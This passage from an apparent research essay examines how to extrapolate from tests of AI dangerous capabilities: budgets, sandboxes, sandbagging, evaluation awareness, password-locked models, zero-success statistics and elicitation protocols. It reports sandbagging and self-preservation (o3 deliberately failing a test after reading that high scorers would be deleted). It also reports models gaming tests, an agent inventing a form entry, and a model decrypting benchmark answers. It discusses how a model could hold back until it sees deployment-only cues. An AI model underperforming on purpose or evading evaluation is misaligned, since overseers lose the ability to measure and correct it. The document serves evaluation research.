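| Novice doing laboratory work | Overstatement | Written tests leave out manual skill and slow, unclear feedback |

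Recent attacks support the second row. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on incidents in which attackers used AI agents against organisations' internet-facing systems. The agents exploited familiar weaknesses with common tools, and some attackers used cheap open models. The attacks were faster and more persistent than before. For targets like these, leaving defenders out of a sandbox makes it more realistic.

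Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks, yet no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. That is some evidence against the most alarming reading of the benchmarks. But the amount of harm also depends on the released model's safeguards, how many people want to misuse it and how long they have had to learn how, so a quiet period after a release could be due to these factors rather than a lack of ability in the model.

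## Can one extrapolate from a model that may know it is being tested?

All the corrections discussed so far, for budgets, tools, defenders and scoring, assume that the agent was trying to succeed in the test. But a language model can recognise a test, and it might hold back because the task is dangerous. More runs wouldn't reveal this if the model held back in all of them. Engineers testing a capacitor don't face this problem, because it breaks down at the same voltage whether or not anyone is measuring it.

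### When an agent stops just before it would succeed

Survival models treat a run that ends without success as a censored observation. The standard estimates are valid only if the reason for ending the run has nothing to do with how soon the agent would have succeeded. A fixed token budget or a power cut meets this condition. When the condition fails, statisticians call the censoring informative. For example, if a technician running a durability test removed every unit that looked about to break, the product would seem far more durable than it is.

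Suppose an agent has a hazard of success h if it keeps trying, but abandons the run with probability w when it is about to succeed. Evaluators then see successes at a rate of (1 − w)h and abandoned runs at a rate of wh. A weaker agent with a true hazard of (1 − w)h that gives up at a rate of wh for unrelated reasons would produce exactly the same data. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 runs of 10 million tokens each if h is 0.1 per million tokens and w is 0.9.

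| | Weaker agent that gives up | Stronger agent that holds back |
|---|---|---|
| True hazard of success, per million tokens | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Runs that succeed | 63 | 63 |
| Runs the agent abandons | 569 | 569 |
| Runs that use the whole budget | 368 | 368 |
| Success rate if the agent always kept trying | 9.5% | 63% |

The standard estimate of the hazard is 0.01 in both columns, which is a tenth of the true figure for the agent that holds back. The evaluators can't estimate w from these results, however many runs they add. Transcripts might help if the agent writes down why it stopped. But an agent could instead keep working without trying hard until its tokens ran out, and then there would be no abandoned runs to investigate.

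If w rises with the danger of the task, so does the bias, and evaluators could measure an agent accurately on harmless tasks but badly underestimate it on dangerous ones.

### Honest failure, refusal and sandbagging

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a capability test. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, and it could also hold back on every task that looks dangerous without considering whether it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien suggests that a model might sandbag because it infers that a high score would lead to more scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from use.

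In an honest failure the model tries and falls short, while in a refusal its safety training leads it to decline or give a deliberately incomplete answer. Refusals can lower a score a great deal, but evaluators can usually see them and correct for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer, so it answered 38 questions correctly, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. If it had answered the refused questions as accurately as the others, it would have scored 86%. OpenAI's warning level was 80%, so whether the model exceeded it depended on how the company treated refusals.

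Evaluators can't make the same correction for sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake.

### When does elicitation reveal what a model can do?

Redwood Research expects a capability evaluation to give an upper bound, a number that the model's score on some measure of risk will not exceed in a particular deployment. The measure might be how many hidden security holes the model inserts into a company's code each month.

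A model that holds back in the test and then performs better in deployment would exceed the bound. Redwood considers two ways to rule this out.

**Prompting.** Evaluators can take a version of the model trained to help with every request and ask it to do the dangerous task. This gives an upper bound on the model's dangerous capability if they have thought of all the likely ways it could underperform, the training has removed most of them, and the rest are improbable. A general reluctance to do harm would probably show up often during training, so developers could train it away, but sandbagging on only a few important tasks might never show up.

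Evaluators then need other evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. Redwood suggests checking whether the model can work out how to sandbag, whether its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and whether it does worse on harder questions, as models normally do. When Redwood published the analysis, its author thought models couldn't yet sandbag in such a targeted way.

One can no longer safely assume that a model does its best on a test. In a 2025 experiment that O'Brien describes, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It solved the problems correctly and then gave answers that earned a failing score, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. OpenAI later instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. OpenAI concluded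 that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Neither experiment shows that models sandbag in ordinary evaluations, and Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no instances of sandbagging by Claude Mythos 5.1. But when a model can sandbag undetected, finding no instances is weaker evidence that it didn't.

Evaluators can instead train the model on the dangerous task. This reveals the model's ability if three conditions hold, and Redwood describes how each could fail.

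| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A model that would sandbag on the test tasks also sandbags on the training tasks | There are only a few tasks, and the model sandbags on one that evaluators kept for the test |
| Training penalises underperformance | People can't demonstrate or recognise the best the model could do |
| Training removes whatever it penalises | There are too few examples, or the model never tries the approaches that training would reward |

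The first failure could easily happen by chance. If evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and randomly choose five for training, a model that sandbags on only one has a 50% chance of never being trained on that task. The second failure becomes more likely as models find strategies that people wouldn't think of, because a model that imitates a human example may then do worse than it could on its own.

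The third depends on the kind of training. Supervised training shows the model correct examples. Redwood expects this to remove sandbagging quickly in many cases, since the model has little to learn beyond not holding back. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts, so it can't strengthen an approach the model never tries. Evaluators could suggest approaches and check that the model follows them, if they can think of good ones.

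### Experiments on models that hide an ability

Researchers have tested these arguments by building models that hide an ability until the prompt contains a password, which the researchers can use to check what the model can really do. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Greenblatt and colleagues built such models in 2024, and that reinforcement learning largely recovered the hidden ability. Later work by Hofstätter and colleagues found that further training generally recovered more than prompting did.

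By the end of 2025 the experiments had become harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A second team had 160 person-hours to find them by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. The second team classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and judged one of the sandbaggers to be "the only model that should be deployed".

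The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It identified the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one honest model, but it lost confidence in its earlier, correct verdict on the other sandbagger. Its final score was two out of five, slightly worse than guessing.

Training was much better at recovering ability than at identifying sandbaggers. Training on a single correct example of the task restored each sandbagging model's full performance. However, the team ran out of time to try this on the second model, and the researchers confirmed that result only afterwards. The same training raised an honest model's score on science questions by 10 percentage points, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

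Someone who only wants an upper bound can use the higher score, whatever caused the improvement. That score may be too high, but this is the safer direction for an error. Training raised one sandbagging model's hacking score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, presumably because training also taught the model to do the task better.

The choice of training examples mattered, as Redwood's first condition implies. Training on a different task helped with the model that sandbagged on many tasks, but not with the one that sandbagged only on hacking. Training the models not to refuse recovered none of the hidden performance.

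Jang and colleagues then showed that reinforcement learning can fail to recover a hidden ability. They trained a small open model to write faulty code when it saw signs of a safety test. Its code passed about 65% of checks normally and about 20% when it saw those signs. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the ability of a less thoroughly trained version but barely changed the score of the most thoroughly trained one. On biology questions, the model became less accurate in the test setting even though reinforcement learning rewarded accuracy.

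Supervised training worked in every case. About 100 steps of training on correct code restored even the most resistant version to its normal level. The examples came from a smaller model, whose best solutions the researchers had selected, so evaluators may not need a stronger model to produce them. They do need correct examples, though, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that these may not exist for the tasks that matter most. For instance, evaluators would have no correct example of an attack that no trusted model or person has completed.

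When evaluators have good examples of the exact task, a low score after supervised training is fairly strong evidence of a real limit. A low score after prompting or reinforcement learning alone is much weaker evidence. But the stronger evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging might be harder to train out of a model that developed it on its own. Experiments with passwords also can't reveal abilities that neither the password nor training brings out.

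### How often models recognise tests

Leading models often recognise that they are in a test, but the reported rates measure different things.

| Model | What the figure measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Evaluations the model correctly identified | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed this | 2.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Samples in Apollo Research's alignment tests in which its reasoning mentioned being evaluated | 41% (51% at maximum effort) |
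| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work for OpenAI staff in which its reasoning did so | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which internal signals linked awareness to a choice it made | 43% |

O'Brien reports the first two figures from UK AI Security Institute tests. Opus 4.6 identified more tests than its predecessor (80% against 72%) but disclosed its awareness less often (2.3% against 11%). Evaluators who looked only at what the model wrote would have thought awareness was falling.

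The two rates for Astra suggest that realistic tests help. OpenAI built the coding simulation from real tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair containing a real one and Astra's simulated one, it picked the simulated one 43% of the time. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would do so 50% of the time.

Evaluation awareness seems to be rising across the industry. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the source of the Mythos 5.2 figure, gives 32% to 36% for three earlier Anthropic models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months. Reinforcement learning may be one cause. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI,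 a speaker says awareness rose even after every example that showed it was removed from an early stage of training.

Researchers can look for unstated awareness of being tested in a model's internal activity, but this is also unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova showing that common detectors mostly respond to the format of the prompt. A detector might therefore give a positive result for any multiple-choice question.

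### Does awareness change scores or only conduct?

The clearest effects of test awareness are on how models behave. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work and used a single environment, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's is unlikely to be chance.

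Awareness of being tested doesn't explain every improvement in behaviour. In the coding simulation, Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had mentioned a test in its reasoning, Astra still had 57% fewer. Unstated awareness could still have played a part.

There is less evidence about how awareness affects ability, and it points in both directions. Awareness can raise a score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised a benchmark for finding obscure information online and decrypted its answers. However, *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites results in which models showed less ability on safety-focused tests than on capability-focused ones. A review, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence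 on behaviour mixed and cites a study that found models more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests.

A test of dangerous capabilities is meant to measure ability, but a request to break into a network or work with a virus also looks like a test of safety. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that one open model, Qwen3-32B, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability than when it treated them as a test of its boundaries. A model could therefore score lower on a dangerous task because it treats the task as a safety test and refuses, even if it is not deliberately hiding what it can do.

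No published study appears to estimate how much awareness of being tested lowers leading models' scores on dangerous tasks. Researchers could measure this by giving a model pairs of equally difficult tasks, one harmless and one dangerous, and adding or removing the clues that suggest a test. The review describes a benchmark with this design, though matching the difficulty of two tasks is hard.

### Safe tests and dangerous deployments

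To be safe, even a very realistic test of an untrusted model has to limit the harm the model could do, while a useful deployment has to give it some power to affect the world. A sufficiently capable model could look for signs of that power and hold back until it found them. The sandbox limits that make extrapolation difficult would then also be its cue to hold back.

The model could treat everything as a test until it saw something that no evaluator could have staged, so it wouldn't have to distinguish tests from deployment reliably. If such a clue appeared in one in a million real interactions, the model would see it about 1,000 times in a billion, and evaluators might never reproduce it. Brazilek and Ornament call this ability to recognise real use "deployment awareness".

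Evaluators also can't easily measure how well a model distinguishes tests from deployment. They could build a simulated deployment and see whether the model tells it apart from a test, but the simulation would have to be safe too, so a model that recognised both as tests would be correct.

One reply is that current models can't yet tell tests from deployment well enough for the argument to apply. When AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, they mostly believed they were in simulations. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, turns this reply into a formal safety argument. It tests whether a model can work out its situation and get around oversight, and argues that a model that fails very likely couldn't scheme successfully in deployment. The paper made this case for the Gemini models of the time. The case becomes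 harder to make as models improve, and a model that could sandbag might fail these tests on purpose.

Another proposal does not rely on the untrusted model's cooperation. Trusted people, with help from AI tools, would explore both safe tests and environments with real access, and try to tell them apart. Evaluators would also train a classifier on records of what these people found. If neither the people nor the classifier could distinguish the two, a model of roughly human-expert ability probably couldn't either. The method would be expensive, and it couldn't rule out a very rare clue that appears only in deployment. A model might also notice clues that people would never think to look for.

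Brazilek and Ornament would instead make real deployments look more like tests, so that a model could never be sure its actions were real. This might deter a model that waits for certainty, but it is so far only a proposal.

The argument matters most for AI systems that act on their own, and has less force when the danger comes from people misusing a model. A model that withholds an ability from evaluators would probably also withhold it from a criminal who makes the same request, unless it could tell the two apart. Someone who stole the weights could train the model on correct examples to bring out the ability, but evaluators can do that first.

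## What do zero successes in testing say about use at scale?

An agent that tries its best and fails every run of a test may still succeed occasionally in deployment, where people may make many more attempts. Evaluators can calculate how high its success rate could be. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

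(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no successes, the bound is about 1% after 300 attempts and 26% after ten.

A success rate of 1% is high if people make thousands of attempts.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance of no success in 300 test runs | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 100,000 attempts |
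|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 99.7% | 1% | 63% |

The 300 failures make a success rate of 1% unlikely, but they hardly help distinguish between lower rates. To be 95% confident that 1,000 attempts in deployment have at most a 5% chance of producing any success, evaluators would need about 58,000 test runs with no successes. At $10 per run, roughly what the AI Security Institute paid for 50 million tokens, that would cost $580,000. The 300 runs are much more reassuring if the attacker gets only one attempt.

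Sandia's engineers use the same calculation for weapon components. Thomas gives an example in which 30 units had to last 100 hours and one failed early. If the engineers record only which units passed, they can claim with 95% confidence that reliability is above 0.851, which allows a failure rate of almost 15%. If they run all 30 units to failure and assume a constant hazard, that lower bound rises to 0.948. Evaluators could similarly gain precision by recording how many tokens each success took, but only if there were some successes.

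### When 300 runs are not 300 independent attempts

The bound assumes that test conditions match deployment, that attempts are independent and that the tasks are representative. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 attempts at each of ten targets, and the agent can either always or never break into a given target. The repeats then add no information, so the evaluators have a sample of ten. Even if they chose those ten targets at random, the upper bound on the share of targets the agent can break into is 26%.

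Using 300 different targets would not make the runs fully independent, because they would still share a model, a scaffold and a scoring program. Suppose that before testing, the evaluators think the agent's success rate is equally likely to be 10% or zero, and allow a 5% chance that a hidden fault in their set-up makes every run fail. After 300 failures, there is still a 4.8% chance that the true rate is 10%. Another million failures would not reduce that chance, because a fault like this would cause those too.

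An attacker can also choose inputs that are much more likely to work than the evaluators' inputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. When the request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most effective of 25 rewordings. An evaluator who tried the original wording 300 times would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers. These figures measure a model's willingness to comply, not its ability, but an attacker can similarly raise the chance of success by picking the weakest of many targets.

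### Predicting success over many attempts

Angell and colleagues also gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, choosing the most likely word at every step, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

A program judged the answers, and with so many answers per request, even rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if none did. Olmo's figure was much lower than Llama's, so such mistakes probably do not explain most of Llama's increase, unless the program made more of them on Llama's answers.

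Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to predict the result from fewer samples. They can't do this from the average success rate alone, because extra attempts, like extra tokens, don't help if the model always solves some tasks and can never solve the rest.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, therefore estimate how success rates vary between tasks. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. They also make more attempts at the hardest tasks, which largely determine the result when the number of attempts is high. They tested the method on mathematics, programming and harmful requests, using data with 10,000 attempts per problem.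 Their predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods, one of which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

The method needs some successes. If every attempt at every task fails, the best-fitting curve puts all the success rates at zero and predicts no successes however many attempts people make. The method also assumes that each attempt is independent and has a fixed chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues say this assumption excludes attackers who adapt their prompts and models that repair their code after seeing it fail.

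### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Researchers can learn more from a test with no successes if they can measure how close the model came to one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular query produces the behaviour in question. A query with a 1 in 1,000 chance will usually produce a harmless answer, but it is a much stronger warning than one with a 1 in a billion chance.

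They convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, they assume that for the highest scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a and b are constants. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score that only one query in n would exceed. That is their forecast for the most dangerous of n queries in deployment.

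The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these extremes follow one of three types of distribution. The line is straight if they follow the Gumbel type. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor, which is 0.75 in this invented example.

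| Number of queries | Elicitation probability that about one query exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

The main experiments covered requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For most of these experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer. This takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers, but it misses correct instructions that are worded differently.

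The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

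Later results are mixed. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast results for the other 70%, and the forecasts matched closely. That was an easy test, because the larger group was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one and a random split would put versions of the same request in both.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. The test and deployment prompts came from the same collection, so a change in conditions does not explain the error.

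They show that the forecast can be too low if the line bends beyond the tested range, or if deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test missed. A better formula would not solve the second problem if results on common inputs carry little information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model to make its worst results easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password game and a simple maze-like world with traps.

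An elicitation probability is harder to define for a hacking agent, whose run may contain thousands of steps. Evaluators could calculate how likely the model is to write each step of a known attack, but they would miss any attack they had not thought of.

### Very low rates in ordinary software

Reliability researchers ran into the limits of testing long before language models existed. Some aircraft software must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing catastrophically in an hour of flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement about ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that barely met it would fail after 10 billion hours on average. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait, on average, about 114 years for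 the first failure.

They found that extrapolating from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs didn't help either. For one program, the trend implied that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take about 340,000 years.

Evaluators of AI agents rarely need to demonstrate rates that low, and they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. The difficulty of testing depends on how many attempts deployment will involve. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program received only one input a month, and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, the engineers could expect to reach the same standard in 16 days.

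Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what people believed beforehand. For an observer who starts with no particular view of the failure rate, the chance that software survives another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run without failure therefore has a 50% chance of failing before it has run for as long again. By the same reasoning, the agent that failed all 300 attempts has a 77% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000.

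A different starting belief changes the answer greatly. Suppose the evaluators had thought there was a 50% chance that the task was impossible for the agent, and had no view of its success rate if the task was possible. After the same 300 failures, they would put the chance of a success in the next 1,000 attempts at about 0.3%. The test can't show which starting belief is right, so evaluators need other evidence that the task is impossible, such as failure on much easier versions of it. Littlewood and Strigini likewise concluded that only strong prior beliefs could justify a claim of very high reliability after a feasible amount of testing, and that engineers seldom had good grounds for such beliefs.

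Other researchers have looked for claims that need weaker beliefs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who can state only part of a belief. For example, an expert might be 95% sure that an agent's success rate is at most 1%, but have no opinion about how high the rate is if that bound is wrong. In the worst case, the rate is 1% if the bound is right and 100% if it is wrong. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is then 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, and most of it comes from the expert's doubt about the bound.

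At modest reliability levels, Bayesian methods shortened tests of IT systems by 40% to 60%, according to *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing* (Roltsch, 2025). That reduction is useful, but far too small to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and that the main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the program that judges the results. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

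### More attempts under the same conditions

A tail forecast extrapolates to more attempts under the same conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study adversaries who adapt. Littlewood and Strigini similarly warned in 1993 that engineers could not use test results from one environment to predict the reliability of ordinary software in another, because nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on a program.

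If an agent can easily do one task in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of containing none that it can easily do. A million tasks in deployment would contain about 100. Evaluators could find such tasks with a larger sample, but a larger sample wouldn't reveal successes that depend on something the sandbox blocks, such as a network connection.

Suppose an agent fails all of 3,000 offline runs, giving an upper bound of 0.1% on its success rate per attempt. Ten more offline attempts would then have at most a 1% chance of producing a success. But if a network connection allows a method that works 5% of the time, ten online attempts have about a 40% chance. Even an accurate forecast for a million offline attempts would not reflect this risk.

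## How should evaluators design tests, set margins and state their claims?

Evaluators should list the ways an agent could succeed before they run any tests, because no forecast can account for a route that the sandbox closed off. For each route, they can note what the agent would need and whether the sandbox allows it. The table gives an example for a test of breaking into a company's network.

| Route | What the agent needs | In an offline sandbox | How evaluators could test it |
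|---|---|---|---|
| Find a new flaw in the company's software | Tokens and time | Open | Allow longer runs |
| Use a published exploit | Web access | Closed | Supply an offline copy of public exploit databases |
| Log in with a leaked password | Data from earlier breaches | Closed | Plant invented leaks in some runs |
| Deceive an employee | Email and someone to reply | Closed | Run a separate test with volunteers |
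| Pick an easier company | Access to many targets | Closed | Simulate many networks, a few of them weak |

Any such list will be incomplete. Evaluators can add to it by asking people with experience of real intrusions and by checking transcripts for things the agent tried but the sandbox blocked. If evaluators can't safely test a route, they should report it as untested, so that readers don't assume the agent tried it and failed.

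### Choosing the test conditions

Evaluators should test several levels of each restriction, such as token budgets of 5, 10, 20 and 50 million, with and without the exploit databases. Testing every combination may be too expensive, but they should at least test the loosest settings together, because loosening one restriction at a time misses gains that depend on loosening two at once.

Evaluators should do most of their runs under conditions as close to deployment as safety allows. The engineers who tested Device-A put most of their devices at one of the cooler temperatures because so few would fail there. Evaluators have an easier choice, because the least restricted runs usually produce the most successes and also require the least extrapolation.

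Evaluators can use records of partial progress to estimate a success rate even when no run succeeds, much as engineers use degradation data to estimate failure rates before anything fails. Suppose an attack has four stages, and an agent completes the first three in 5 of 50 runs but never the fourth. With no successes in 50 runs, evaluators can only put an upper bound of about 6% on its success rate. If they then start new runs at the fourth stage and the agent finishes 30% of them, they can estimate its overall success rate as 10% × 30%, or 3%. This assumes that an agent placed at the fourth stage does as well as one that got there by itself, which may be wrong if the agent learns something about the network in the earlier stages.

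Evaluators should also hold back one looser condition to check their forecast. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of runs at 5 million tokens, 15% at 10 million and 20% at 20 million. A steady gain of 5 points per doubling predicts about 27% at 50 million. If the evaluators then do 100 runs at 50 million and 45 succeed, the forecast has failed, and they shouldn't use the same curve to predict results at 500 million. Twenty runs would often be too few to reveal an error of this size.

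The check is convincing only if evaluators write down the forecast first. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting the results. Even with a forecast recorded in advance, a successful check across token budgets supports only forecasts about token budgets.

### Bringing out the agent's ability

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the AI Security Institute in July 2025, describes a checklist that the institute's research teams use. Researchers establish a baseline, choose an analysis type and run a pilot study before the main experiment. They guard against data leakage, which could make a technique look better than it is. They also look for and fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and work through the prompting methods that might raise its score.

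The institute's researchers report techniques that failed as well as those that worked, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. These records would also help anyone extrapolating from the results, because a low score is better evidence of a real limit if ten serious attempts to raise it made no difference.

The protocol treats elicitation as a way to model attackers with different technical skills, subject knowledge and computing resources. Evaluators could therefore report one score for a novice with a chat window and another for a funded team with its own scaffold. The two scores may differ greatly. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

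Evaluators can't tell from the checklist when they have done enough, and the institute describes the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms. METR (2024) offers a partial stopping rule for failures that come from trade-offs, such as over-careful checking. Evaluators may stop once they have made a reasonable effort to fix at least the five most important types of these failures on practice tasks. The number five is arbitrary, but a stated rule lets readers judge how much effort went into a score.

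Common standards are less developed for agent evaluations than for simpler tests. A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves scaffold design and sandbox configuration to other publications. These are two of the choices that matter most for extrapolation.

### Reporting a curve

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance over a range of budgets. The low end of the curve shows what people with little money could do, and the high end what well-resourced attackers could do. A single score doesn't show this difference, or whether the agent was still improving when it ran out of tokens.

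Evaluators can plot a curve of results against budget without extra runs, because they can read the results for smaller budgets from the long runs. Those results may be slightly inaccurate if the agent paces itself to the budget it was given.

McFadyen and colleagues also want evaluators to explain whether a larger budget let the model solve new tasks or just solve the same ones more reliably. They ask evaluators to justify the test's rules based on the situation it represents. For example, telling a model whether its answer is correct makes sense when the real task provides that feedback, as running code does, but makes less sense when the task is open-ended expert reasoning.

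### Testing in real settings

Evaluators can also reduce extrapolation by making the test more like real-world conditions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-world evaluation" for a long, messy, real-world task that researchers assess by studying a few runs closely. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA.

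For their own first test, they asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but four of the interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, since the agent had lost track of its login details.

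The logs contained information that a pass mark would have left out. The agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, and the finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. The agent also cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3 by changing how it checked on Apple's review.

The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was for building and submitting the app. Setup took another $50 and eight hours of work. Larger projects cost much more. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler. At such prices, researchers can rarely afford enough runs to estimate a success rate. One success in one attempt shows that the task is possible, but it establishes with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 5%. If the single attempt fails, the rate could still be as high as 95% at the same confidence level.

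Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Other researchers can't repeat a run exactly, because the internet changes. The results can't reliably rank models, expert review takes time, and human help can make an agent look more independent than it was. To reduce these problems, they recommend that researchers state what they are measuring, record every intervention, publish the logs, monitor the agent live, do a trial run first and report the cost.

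They told their agent that it was being evaluated, arguing correctly that success demonstrates a capability whether or not the agent knows about the test. However, an agent that knows it is being tested could fail on purpose.

The main obstacle to testing dangerous capabilities realistically is that the test can do real damage. Evaluators can't let an agent attack strangers' networks, but they can ask a network's owner for permission or attack a faithful copy, as the AI Security Institute did with its own research platform. They can also choose a harmless task that needs similar skills, but then they have to extrapolate from that task to the dangerous one.

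### What developers and the EU Code promise

Some company policies used to have more specific rules on elicitation and margins than they do now. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company once required using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a 6× buffer between a model and a dangerous threshold. In October 2024 it replaced these figures with a requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries" and give informal estimates of future progress. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to support a precise buffer. An earlier version of the policy then allowed Anthropic to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds.

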